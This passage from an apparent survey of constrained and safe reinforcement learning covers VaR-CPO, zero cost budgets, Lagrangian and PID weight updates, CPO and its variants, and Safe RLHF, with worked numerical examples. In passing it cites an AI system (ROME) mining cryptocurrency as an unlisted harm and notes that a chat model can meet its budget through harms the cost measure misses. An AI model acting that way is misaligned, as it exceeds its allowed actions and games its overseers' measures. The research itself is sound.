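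Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to avoid the need for failures altogether. (They also proposed the Dejavu procedure for replacing policies after release.) Their algorithm, VaR-CPO, infers the risk from the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost, using the one-sided Chebyshev inequality:

P(C ≥ ρ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ρ − μ)²), provided that μ < ρ

The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. If the right-hand side is at most ε, the chance constraint must hold too. VaR-CPO therefore replaces the chance constraint with the stronger condition

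(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ρ − μ)²

which changes smoothly as the policy changes, so the algorithm can tell which way to adjust the policy even when no episode has crossed the threshold.

Reinforcement learning algorithms need a sum of separate step costs, and the variance isn't one. Tangri and Calliess solve this by adding yₜ, the cost so far in the episode, to what the agent observes. Without discounting, C² = Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ), so the algorithm can treat each term as the cost of one step. It then updates the policy much as Constrained Policy Optimization does. If the mean cost reaches ρ, the inequality no longer applies, and the algorithm tries to reduce the mean until it applies again. Their theorem limits how far an update can overshoot the constraint but doesn't rule out overshoot.

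VaR-CPO was tested on two simulated tasks, with five runs of each. In the first, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of snow and ice. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which happens 10% of the time. Ice costs less on average, at 1.5 per tile, but six ice tiles in a row carry an 11% chance of at least two slips and a total cost of 23 or more. The 95th percentile of total cost was not allowed to exceed 15. Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits only the average cost, took the ice. An algorithm that limits conditional value at risk met the limit on average but still had some violations. Only VaR-CPO switched entirely to the snow.

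In the second task, a four-legged robot had to run fast with at most a 10% chance of draining its battery. With a 500-unit battery, the robot's untrained policy was already safe, and VaR-CPO was the only algorithm that trained without a single depletion. With a 50-unit battery, the untrained policy was unsafe, so some failures during training were unavoidable. VaR-CPO was still the only algorithm to bring energy use under control while earning a competitive reward. The claim of zero violations "in feasible environments" therefore depends on whether the untrained policy is already safe.

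It also depends on the kind of harm. Energy use builds up gradually, so VaR-CPO could estimate its variance from episodes in which the battery never ran out. (Constrained Policy Optimization received a cost only when the battery died, so the experiment compared cost signals as well as methods.) But if an accident comes without warning, the crashing policy's cost has a mean and variance of zero in any batch without accidents, and VaR-CPO would treat the policy as perfectly safe.

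The inequality also becomes very strict at the low probabilities that matter for catastrophes. With ρ = 100, μ = 25 and ε = 5%, the standard deviation of the cost can be at most about 17. If ε is one in a million, it can be at most 0.075, and hardly any real system has costs that vary so little. So we would use VaR-CPO for harms that accumulate and the operator can tolerate occasionally, such as a drained battery or an overheated motor.

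### The case for a budget of zero

A budget of zero seems natural for a harm that is unacceptable even once, and Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for it in *SB-TRPO*. They accept positive budgets for things like wear and tear, but they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure. They add that designers in practice pick a positive budget that lets the algorithm learn. The amount of violation learning seems to need ranges from well below 1 on their easiest tasks to about 17 on the hardest, so a budget chosen this way reflects the difficulty of the task.

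The mathematics is convenient too. If costs can't be negative, their average can be zero only if the probability of any cost is zero:

J_C(π) = 0 exactly when P(c(sₜ) > 0 at some step t) = 0

An ordinary expected-cost constraint with d = 0 thus expresses "never", and existing algorithms can take it as input, but the cost function must record only the catastrophe. In the table, a zero budget on total cost also rejects the bumping policy, because it touches the furniture. A zero budget on a separate cost for serious accidents rejects the crashing policy but allows the bumping policy.

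To test whether a looser budget increases reward, Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for the existing algorithms in their comparison. On the easier tasks, the policies became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but the policies became clearly less safe.

Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, addresses a common failure under zero budgets, in which the agent becomes so cautious that it stops doing its task. When Constrained Policy Optimization can't find an acceptable policy nearby, it ignores reward and cuts cost as fast as it can. An agent may then learn never to enter a room that contains a hazard, when it could have learned to walk around the hazard. SB-TRPO asks for only part of the possible reduction at each update:

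1. It estimates the lowest expected cost that a small change to the policy could reach.
2. It requires a fixed fraction β of that reduction, with β = 0.75 in the main experiments.
3. Among the small changes that achieve this, it looks for the one that earns the most reward.

For example, if the current cost is 20 and a small change could reduce it to 16, the new policy must cut the cost to 17 or less and can use the remaining freedom to improve at the task. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealized version, with exact calculations and a finite number of states, converges to the lowest achievable cost and the best reward available at that cost.

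One study compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms, all with a budget of zero, on seven simulated tasks. On three of the tasks, 98% to 100% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violations. On the other four, which required a robot to steer among many hazards, 66% to 79% had none. Some algorithms were safer on these four tasks but achieved almost nothing. In the task where a car drives to a series of goals, C-TRPO, a relative of Constrained Policy Optimization, avoided violations in 89% of episodes but earned a reward of −2.1, compared with 2.1 for SB-TRPO.

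SB-TRPO offers a good compromise between safety and reward, but a policy that has an unsafe event in a third of its episodes falls far short of "never". Its average cost on the car task was 18, which is within Safety Gym's usual budget of 25. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed. They also assume that training happens in simulation and do not address safety during training, so these results do not support using SB-TRPO to learn on a live system.

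### No room below zero

A zero budget also voids the guarantees of many methods, because those guarantees require a policy whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin (Slater's condition). Under a budget of 25, a policy with an expected cost of 10 has a margin of 15, but when the budget is zero and costs can't be negative, even a perfect policy has no margin.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every policy its algorithm runs after an initial estimation phase is safe, but its bounds include a term that can grow as 1/ϱ², where ϱ is the largest margin any policy achieves. Halving the margin can quadruple that term, and the bound is meaningless when the margin is zero. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that, in its setting, no method can ensure zero violation without Slater's condition.

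A budget of zero causes a more practical problem for Lagrangian methods. These methods raise the weight on cost when a policy is over budget and lower it when the policy is under budget. Since no policy can be under a budget of zero, the weight can never fall. Wagner and colleagues note that results then depend heavily on the starting weight. If it is too low, the policy may behave unsafely, and if it is too high, the policy may stay overcautious permanently.

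A tiny positive budget, such as one catastrophe per million episodes, restores a margin in theory, but the margin is far too small for an algorithm to measure from a few dozen episodes. Such a budget does state the remaining risk openly, and it isn't arbitrary if it comes from an exposure sum. It is more practical, though, to forbid the catastrophe at every step and set an ordinary budget on something that comes before it. If a robot must never strike a person, the budget could cover the time it spends within a metre of anyone. A policy can stay comfortably below that budget, and the algorithm can measure how close it is to the limit.

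### Harms without a label, and warnings before harm

These constraints apply only to harms that the cost function records. Some Safety Gym tasks include a fragile vase that the robot isn't penalized for hitting, so a policy that hits the vase in every episode can have a perfect safety score. A constraint can even make such harm more likely if the easiest way around a penalized hazard goes through the vase. On a real system, a harm may be missing from the cost function because nobody noticed it.

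Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the task. We find the second point fairly convincing, because a team can reuse and improve a list of prohibitions from one project to the next. But the list doesn't help with a harm nobody has put on it, such as ROME's cryptocurrency mining.

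Even when harm is labelled correctly, the cost can come too late. If the cost is 1 at the moment of a collision and 0 before it, the agent has to collide to learn anything from the cost. Achiam and colleagues dealt with this in their original experiments by training a predictor of failure and using it to adjust the cost. Ray and colleagues left this predictor out of their tests.

To define when a warning has to come, Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action carries some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. One can find all of these states by working backwards from the states where harm occurs. For example, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it can't steer away, it will hit an obstacle 8 metres ahead. A cost that starts 5 metres from the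 obstacle would therefore come too late to serve as a warning, while one that starts at 15 metres leaves time to brake.

A near-miss cost needs to be checked against real incidents to see how often it gives a warning in time and how often a near miss leads to harm. If one near miss in 10,000 ends in a collision, a budget of five near misses per episode permits an average of one collision per 2,000 episodes. Some harms, such as deleting a database, have no near misses to count, so the constraint has to forbid the command that causes them.

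## Methods that meet the budget only at the end of training

If violations during training do no harm, an algorithm can try any number of unsafe policies before it finds one that satisfies the constraint. The usual methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward, and they differ mainly in how they choose the weight.

### A fixed penalty

A fixed-penalty method keeps the same weight ν throughout training and looks for the policy with the highest value of

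J(π) − ν J_C(π)

With ν = 2, one more unit of cost is worthwhile only if it brings more than two units of reward. The method is easy to use because any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this quantity. Its drawback, which Ray and colleagues raised against penalties, is that nobody knows beforehand which weight will produce the required cost.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured how much the right weight varies (*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025, revised March 2026). On each of eight simulated tasks, they trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per weight and 35 million steps per run. Holding the cost at 25 required a weight of about 0.73 on a task in which a robot pushes a box, and about 4.33 on one in which it presses buttons. Tightening the budget to 10 raised the weight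 for the button task to 7.95. The training procedure rescaled reward and cost to have equal influence at a weight of 1, so differences in units don't explain the spread.

Even the exact right weight may not be enough. Take an invented delivery robot that chooses a route once per episode, with a budget of 25:

- The short route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40.
- The long route earns a reward of 4 at a cost of 10.

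The best acceptable policy picks a route by coin toss, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of exactly 25. With a penalty of ν per unit of cost, the short route scores 10 − 40ν and the long route scores 4 − 10ν. The short route scores higher when ν is below 0.2, and the long route scores higher when ν is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, both routes and every mixture of them score 2, so the penalized score does not favor the coin toss over taking the short route every time.

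### Adjusting the weight during training

A Lagrangian method searches for the weight and the policy together. It treats the constrained problem as

max over π, min over ν ≥ 0, of J(π) − ν (J_C(π) − d)

If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and a large enough ν makes the policy's score arbitrarily low. If the policy is under budget, the lowest score comes from ν = 0, which leaves the reward unchanged. The solution is therefore the best policy within the budget.

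In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and changes the policy a little to increase J − νJ_C. Then it changes the weight according to how far the measured cost was from the budget:

ν ← max(0, ν + α (J_C − d))

The step size α sets how fast the weight changes. Lagrangian methods tend to exceed the budget early in training because this rule raises the weight only after the agent has incurred excess cost.

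Suppose the budget allows 25 unsafe steps per episode, and the untrained policy takes 60 and continues to do so until the weight reaches 3.5, when it becomes safe. If the weight starts at zero and α = 0.01, each update adds 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, so the weight reaches 3.5 after ten updates. At 30 episodes per update, the agent takes 18,000 unsafe steps in that time, while the budget allows 7,500.

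Holding the cost at 60 is a simplification. A real policy's cost usually falls gradually as the weight rises, which shrinks the excess and so slows the rise in the weight. A higher starting weight would shorten this phase but could make the policy overcautious.

A larger α would raise the weight faster. With α = 0.1, it would reach 3.5 after one update. But proofs that the basic method converges rely on the weight changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this implies many violations before the penalty takes full effect. They also found that a fast-moving weight can stop the agent from learning its task.

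### Oscillation and PID control

The weight usually overshoots the right value because the policy takes time to respond, and the weight keeps rising while the cost is above 25. Suppose it reaches 5 in the example, and the policy becomes so cautious that its cost drops to 10. Each update then lowers the weight by 0.15, so it takes ten updates to get back to 3.5. During those updates, the agent earns less reward than it safely could. If the weight then falls too far, the cost rises over the budget again.

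Stooke and colleagues recognized this pattern from control engineering. The basic rule adds up all past differences between cost and budget, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates. They replaced it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes three quantities after each batch k:

Δₖ = J_C(πₖ) − d

Iₖ = max(0, Iₖ₋₁ + Δₖ)

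∂ₖ = max(0, J_C(πₖ) − J_C(πₖ₋₁))

and sets the weight to

ν = max(0, K_P Δₖ + K_I Iₖ + K_D ∂ₖ)

The designer chooses the settings K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the basic Lagrangian method.

The proportional term K_P Δₖ responds to the present excess. In the worked example, K_P = 0.05 would immediately add 1.75 to the weight, so the weight would reach 3.5 after five updates instead of ten, and unsafe steps would fall to 9,000. The proportional term is zero once the cost returns to 25, so the weight drops immediately, which reduces overshoot. The derivative term K_D ∂ₖ increases the weight whenever the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within the budget.

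Stooke and colleagues tested this controller in Safety Gym. In a navigation task with a four-legged robot and a budget of 50, they first raised the step size of the basic method. This reduced and eventually eliminated the oscillations, but it also sacrificed much of the reward. In another task, they traced a similar loss of reward to the weight jumping between extremes, which left the agent little chance to improve at its task. With a proportional term, the cost stayed steady over a wide range of step sizes and the reward stayed high. The total excess cost during training also fell in all four environments they examined, except at the largest step sizes, where the integral term dominated.

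PID control reduces violations during training but can't prevent them, because the controller has to measure a cost before it can respond. Papers disagree on how much it helps. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID method and a basic Lagrangian method, even after extensive tuning. Dai, Ji and colleagues consider PID control hard to apply because it is sensitive to its three settings (*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

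Dai and colleagues instead add a penalty on the square of the excess. The effective weight on cost then becomes

max(0, ν + σ (J_C − d))

where σ is the strength of the extra penalty. With ν = 1, σ = 0.2 and a budget of 25, the penalty begins at a cost of 20, before any violation. At a cost of 60, the effective weight is 8. This is much like a proportional term, but there is only one strength to choose, and the algorithm increases it automatically if violations remain large.

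### When only the average policy is safe

Some convergence proofs cover only the average of a run's policies because the individual policies can oscillate. With the basic Lagrangian method, the weight for the delivery robot can keep moving above and below 0.2, which makes the policy switch between the two routes. If it spends equal time on each, its average cost over training is 25, even though each individual policy has a cost of either 40 or 10.

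Using this average as a policy requires saving every iterate and picking one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. An operator who picked one of the delivery robot's iterates at random and kept it would have a 50% chance of getting the policy with a cost of 40.

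The same problem appears in bounds on total violations during training. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two sums, which later papers call weak and strong regret:

weak regret = Σₖ (J_C(πₖ) − d)

strong regret = Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

Weak regret lets slack in one episode cancel a violation in another, while strong regret adds up only the violations. Strong regret is the same as the constraint violation regret that Simão and colleagues discuss. If the delivery robot alternates between routes for 1,000 episodes, its weak regret is zero and its strong regret is 500 × 15 = 7,500.

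Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on strong regret for algorithms that solve a linear program in every episode, but only on weak regret for Lagrangian methods. They left open whether strong regret could be bounded for Lagrangian methods too. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can. In the paper's simulations of a small random problem, the basic Lagrangian method kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran, so the cancellation also matters in practice.

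Their remedy is regularization. It gives the policy a bonus for randomness (entropy) and pulls the weight gently towards zero. With an entropy bonus of strength 1, the best policy for the delivery robot takes the short route with probability

1 / (1 + exp(30ν − 6))

At ν = 0.2, this gives exactly the coin toss. At ν = 0.21, the robot takes the short route about 43% of the time, at an average cost of about 22.8. Without the bonus, the same small error in the weight would have made it take the long route every time. The policy now changes smoothly with the weight, so both can converge.

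*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* reports that the guarantee in Müller and colleagues' earlier analysis requires a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε¹⁴, where ε is the permitted error of the final policy. At that rate, halving the error would take 16,384 times as many episodes. The paper improves the rate to 1/ε⁶, or 64 times as many, and extends the guarantee to some problems with too many states to list in a table.

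*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds a safety margin. At episode t, the algorithm uses a budget of d − εₜ, where the margin εₜ shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), apart from logarithmic factors. The learning error shrinks at least as fast, so the margin eventually covers it and violations stop. The total excess is therefore nearly constant, however long training continues. The margin also slows convergence to the best reward.

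This is the closest that the theory of Lagrangian methods has come to safe exploration, but the constant may be large because it includes an early phase in which the theorem allows the maximum possible violation in every episode. In experiments on problems with 20 states, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin from the proof by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. The algorithm kept violations near zero with this smaller margin.

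Lu and colleagues offer a useful way to get a single policy from an oscillating run. Their algorithm keeps the final weight, discards the run's policies, and trains a new policy for that weight with an entropy bonus. They prove that this policy comes close to meeting the constraint. Among the versions that update the policy only once per change of weight, the fastest needs a number of policy updates that grows as 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error ε takes about 11 times as many updates.

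These recent proofs cover policies that are tables or fairly simple functions of fixed features. People mostly train neural networks, for which the proofs are a reason to try regularization, but the trained policy still needs testing.

### How well automatic updates work

Spoor and colleagues also compared ways of setting the weight. They tested two budgets on each of their eight tasks, for 16 settings, and trained ten policies per setting with each method. The fixed weights came from the earlier sweep, which had taken 250 runs per task. The table shows the number of settings in which the average cost over the last 5% of training was within the budget.

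| How the weight was set | Settings within budget | Worst result relative to budget |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight from the sweep | 9 of 16 | 506 against a budget of 400 |
| Basic Lagrangian update | 12 of 16 | 27.8 against a budget of 25 |
| PID update | 9 of 16 | 27.5 against a budget of 10 |

The basic update did best by this measure, and when it went over budget, the excess was small. No method earned the most reward within budget on every task, and changing only the budget sometimes changed which method was best.

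The poor PID result is weak evidence about how a well-tuned controller would perform, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used values of K_P such as 0.25 and 1, which are thousands of times larger, so the proportional term may have been too weak to matter.

Individual runs also varied a lot. In a task where a robot circles inside a safe area, the basic update had an average cost of 19.9, under the budget of 25, but the standard deviation across runs was 7.7. If the costs follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of runs would end up over budget.

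Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should therefore train with a stricter budget than they need. The answer depends on how much the stricter budget reduces the reward. In the circling task, tightening the budget from 25 to 10 made no real difference to the reward under the basic update (41.8 and 42.4). In a task where the robot drives to a series of goals, the same change cut the reward from 22.8 to 6.6. A developer would be able to tell which kind of task they have from a few short runs at different budgets.

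### When safe convergence is enough

A Lagrangian method is the right choice when training happens in a simulator or sandbox that contains the harm, and someone can test the finished policy before it acts on anything real. It should also make sense to measure the harm as an average. The method needs little prior knowledge, and each additional constraint requires only another weight.

Fine-tuning a chat model that only writes text fits this description well, since users don't normally see its answers during training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts from two sets of human judgements, one about which answers are more helpful and one about which are more harmful. From these it trains a reward model r and a cost model c, which score an answer y to a prompt x. It then adjusts the chat model's policy π to solve

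maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

with a Lagrangian weight and an extra term that keeps the new model close to the original. The developers did this in three rounds.

Recent papers still use this formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it in a language-model experiment but caps the weight. The cap stops the weight from growing forever when no policy can meet the budget, but a cap that is too low can leave the final policy over budget. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

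Other successors change the constraint, because the average cost over prompts can be low even when a few answers are very harmful, and it can be hard to verify. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of these methods, HC-RLHF (2025) and RAD (2026). HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

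Researchers have also tried to avoid adjusting a weight during reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. With any of these methods, a chat model can meet its budget by producing harmful answers that the measure of harm misses.

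### Choosing and testing the policy to release

When training stops, the latest policy's cost may be at the peak of an oscillation. It is safer to save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy) at regular intervals over the last part of training and choose among them. The team should run each saved policy on new episodes, with the policy configured as it will be after release. Costs from the training log are a poor guide because they may combine data from several policies and include the effects of exploratory actions.

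Choosing a checkpoint by its measured cost creates a bias. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints, all with a true average cost of 27 against a budget of 25, and runs each for 30 episodes. If the cost has a standard deviation of 15 between episodes, each checkpoint has about a 23% chance of appearing to be within the budget. The chance that at least one does is over 99%, so a team that releases the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost will almost certainly believe that it meets the budget when it doesn't.

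A procedure that avoids this has four steps:

1. Discard the checkpoints whose measured cost is over the budget or only just within it.
2. Choose the one with the highest reward among the rest.
3. Run that policy on a new set of episodes that played no part in the choice.
4. Release it only if the upper 95% confidence limit on its average cost is within the budget.

The number of episodes needed in the third step depends on how far the policy's true cost is below the budget. With a true cost of 22, a budget of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, about 70 episodes give the policy an even chance of passing, and about 215 give it a 90% chance. If the true cost were 24, a 90% chance would require about 1,930 episodes. Training with a slightly stricter budget can therefore save a lot of testing.

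These figures assume that the average is roughly normally distributed. That assumption can be badly wrong when a few episodes account for most of the cost, so the team should also look at the worst episodes. In one *Saute RL* comparison, where a simulated car drives to goals, the PID method had a lower average cost than the basic Lagrangian method (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64).

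If the chosen policy fails, the team can train further with a tighter budget or try another checkpoint, but the next test needs new episodes and a stricter confidence level. The team can set that level by dividing a total error probability among the tests, as in Dejavu.

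## Methods that constrain every policy update

A Lagrangian method measures a policy's constraint cost by running it, and only then adjusts the penalty. A per-update method uses data from the current policy to predict the next policy's cost, and accepts the update only if the predicted cost is within the limit. If the first policy were safe and every prediction were correct, the whole run would be safe. In practice the predictions contain errors, so anyone choosing such a method needs to know how large the errors can be and what happens after a bad one.

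Most of these methods build on Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO).

### How CPO makes an update

Suppose a policy has two parameters, rather than the thousands in the neural networks from Achiam and colleagues' experiments. Raising either parameter by 1 adds 1 to the expected reward, but raising the first also adds 10 to the expected cost. The policy's current expected cost is 24 per episode, and the limit is 25.

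CPO first runs this policy for a batch of episodes. From the batch it estimates the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra future cost to expect from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The predicted cost of a candidate policy π is

J_C(π) ≈ J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

This average uses the candidate's actions but takes its states from the current policy's batch, so the prediction leaves out the effect of visiting different states. For example, a robot that starts to run faster may reach parts of a room for which the batch has no data.

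To keep this error small, CPO limits how much one update can change the policy. It measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The average divergence over the states in the batch must be at most δ, and the policies within this limit make up the trust region. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01. If the agent draws a single action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this limit lets the mean move by about 14% of a standard deviation.

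CPO then looks for the best policy that is inside both the trust region and the budget. An exact search is impractical for a neural network, so the algorithm treats reward and cost as straight lines near the current policy, and the divergence as a quadratic curve. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to J_C(πₖ) + bᵀx ≤ d and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b contain the rates at which reward and cost change with each parameter, and the matrix H converts parameter changes into divergence. When both limits bind, the solution is

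x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ

where λ scales the step to fit the trust region and ν is a weight on cost. A Lagrangian method carries its weight over from one update to the next, but CPO calculates ν from scratch each time.

In the example, let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.02, so the change can have a length of at most 0.2. Without a budget, the best update would raise each parameter by 0.141 and bring the cost to 25.4. CPO raises the first parameter by 0.1 and the second by 0.173. This brings the predicted cost to exactly 25 and still achieves about 97% of the unconstrained gain in reward.

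Because its linear approximations are inexact, CPO finishes with a backtracking line search. The search checks the proposed policy against the original prediction formula and the divergence limit, and shortens the step until the policy passes. This check reuses the old batch, so CPO first measures the new policy's cost in the next batch, when the policy is already acting.

Sometimes the current policy is so far over budget that the trust region contains no acceptable policy. CPO then ignores reward and takes the largest permitted step towards lower cost. In the example, one of these recovery updates can cut the cost by 2. A policy that costs 30 would need two recovery updates and then an ordinary one to get back to 25, so the agent would run full batches at costs of 30, 28 and 26. With 50 episodes per batch, those three batches would contain 450 more unsafe steps than the budget allows.

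### What the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an update can overshoot. If the algorithm solves the trust-region problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state, in absolute value. If ε = 0.1, switching to the new policy for a single step changes the expected future cost by at most 0.1. The bound applies to each updated policy separately, so the permitted excess doesn't accumulate across updates.

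The excess can still be huge. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The theorem's bound of d + 140 is therefore higher than the cost of any possible policy, so it rules nothing out. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which would raise the excess over d to about 563 for the same ε, and their budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10.

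To guarantee an excess of at most 1 in the first calculation, δ would have to shrink by a factor of roughly 20,000, to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The mean action in the earlier illustration could then move by only 0.1% of a standard deviation per update, so covering the same distance would take about 140 times as many updates, each with its own batch of episodes.

This calculation keeps ε at 0.1, which may be too pessimistic because smaller policy changes usually reduce ε. If ε shrank in proportion to the step, δ would only have to fall by a factor of about 140. But the trust region limits the average change over states, while ε depends on the worst state, so a small δ doesn't ensure a small ε.

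CPO may exceed its budget by less than the 140 this bound allows, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### From the theorem to the code

The name CPO covers three different things, which explains much of the disagreement about how safe it is.

| Version of CPO | What it relies on | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Exact theoretical update | Exact averages and a safe first policy | Every iterate keeps the budget |
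| Trust-region update | Exact averages and a trust region that contains an acceptable policy | Any excess stays within the bound above |
| The algorithm people run | Limited batches, learned estimates and straight-line approximations | No proven limit |

The exact update adds the worst possible prediction error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget. If the first policy is safe, this problem always has a solution, because the algorithm can leave the policy unchanged. But for the values above, the added term is about 1,400 times the square root of the divergence, so a policy with a margin of 1 could hardly change. Achiam and colleagues therefore replaced the added term with a trust region.

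CPO's code introduces further errors because it estimates a policy's cost from a batch of episodes. Suppose a policy's true average cost is 26, the budget is 25, and the cost has a standard deviation of 15 between episodes. In a batch of 50 episodes, the measured average will be 25 or less about 32% of the time, and CPO will treat the policy as safe. A batch of 400 episodes would reduce this to about 9%, but the unsafe policy would run for all 400 episodes before the algorithm could respond.

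Achiam and colleagues expected such errors and also used their failure predictor as a safety factor. They added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 for the legged robots) to the cost, which left a margin below the real budget. They report that this offset almost all of the approximation error.

Some settings also affected safety, including one that controls how far into the future the algorithm looks when it estimates cost advantages. At its maximum value, the estimates for the more complex robots became much too large and led to unsafe updates. Achiam and colleagues found a better value by trying three. On a live system, each trial would expose the operator to more violations.

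### Projection back to the budget

CPO considers reward and cost together. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update into two steps. The first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit, the second moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within it. PCPO needs no line search.

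In the two-parameter example, the first step raises both parameters by 0.141, which gives a predicted cost of 25.4. The projection then lowers the first parameter to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. The predicted cost is 25, as with CPO, but the gain in reward is 0.241 instead of 0.273.

PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO when it starts from a policy within the budget. The main difference appears when the policy is already over it. From a cost of 30, PCPO would project straight back to a predicted cost of 25 in one update, where CPO would need three. However, this takes it well outside the trust region, with a divergence of about 0.135 against a limit of 0.02. Predictions are less reliable over such a distance, and Yang and colleagues prove a correspondingly looser bound, in which δ becomes

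δ + (J_C(πₖ) − d)² / (2bᵀH⁻¹b)

For the policy at 30, this is 0.145 instead of 0.02, so the permitted excess is about 2.7 times as large for the same ε. In the PCPO paper's own tests on two safety tasks and two traffic tasks, PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods, with about 15% more reward.

### An allowance for every state

A budget on total cost doesn't specify how much risk an agent can take in a particular state. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) divides the budget into a separate limit for each state. These limits come from a Lyapunov function, an idea from control theory, which here caps the cost still to come from each state.

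The construction starts from a policy that is known to be safe. Suppose it has an expected cost of 10, the budget is 25 and γ = 0.99. The simplest version of the method gives every state an allowance of

(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π)) = 0.01 × (25 − 10) = 0.15

In each state, the new policy's choice of action may raise the expected future cost by at most 0.15 over the old policy's choice. With discounting, these allowances add up to 0.15 / 0.01 = 15, so the new policy's total expected cost can't exceed 25. The new policy then serves as the safe policy for the next update.

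This argument holds if the estimates of future cost are exact and the limit holds in every state. With a neural network, there are too many possible states to check, so Chow and colleagues offer two approximations. One adjusts the network's parameters and averages the limits over sampled states. With the simple allowance above, this gives the same constraint as CPO, and they note that CPO without its line search is a special case of their method.

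The other approximation corrects individual actions. Suppose the old policy would drive a robot at 0.5 metres per second, and each additional metre per second adds 0.5 to the expected future cost. If that cost may rise by at most 0.15, the robot can drive at up to 0.8 metres per second. When the network outputs 1.2, a final layer lowers it to 0.8. This resembles a runtime filter, but the layer limits a learned estimate of average future cost, so an action it allows may still cause an accident.

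Chow and colleagues' methods can also learn from older policies' data, which CPO discards. This can reduce the number of episodes needed on a live system, but they found that using the older data made the constraint harder to satisfy. They concede that CPO, PCPO and their own methods all have "no provable safety guarantee" once errors in the learned estimates are considered.

They also trained a navigation policy in simulation and ran it on a 150-kilogram robot in an office. They used the total energy of collisions as the cost so that the robot could brush against a wall but not ram anything. In simulation, every method they tried ended up over the budget. The real robot covered 500 metres and avoided obstacles and people, but it wasn't learning during the run, so the test is not evidence about safety during training on hardware.

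Collision energy accounts for severity because it increases with the square of speed. At its top speed of 7 kilometres per hour, the robot has about 95 times the energy it has at 0.2 metres per second. A policy can still meet an average budget despite a rare full-speed collision, as the crashing policy did.

### A barrier inside the trust region

CPO takes no account of the budget until a policy within reach would break it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this makes it swing back and forth across the limit. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, builds the constraint into the measure of distance between policies. The trust region becomes

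KL divergence + β × barrier ≤ δ

where β sets the strength of the barrier. If m is the margin below the budget and a is the predicted increase in cost, the barrier in their experiments is

a − (m − a) log(m / (m − a))

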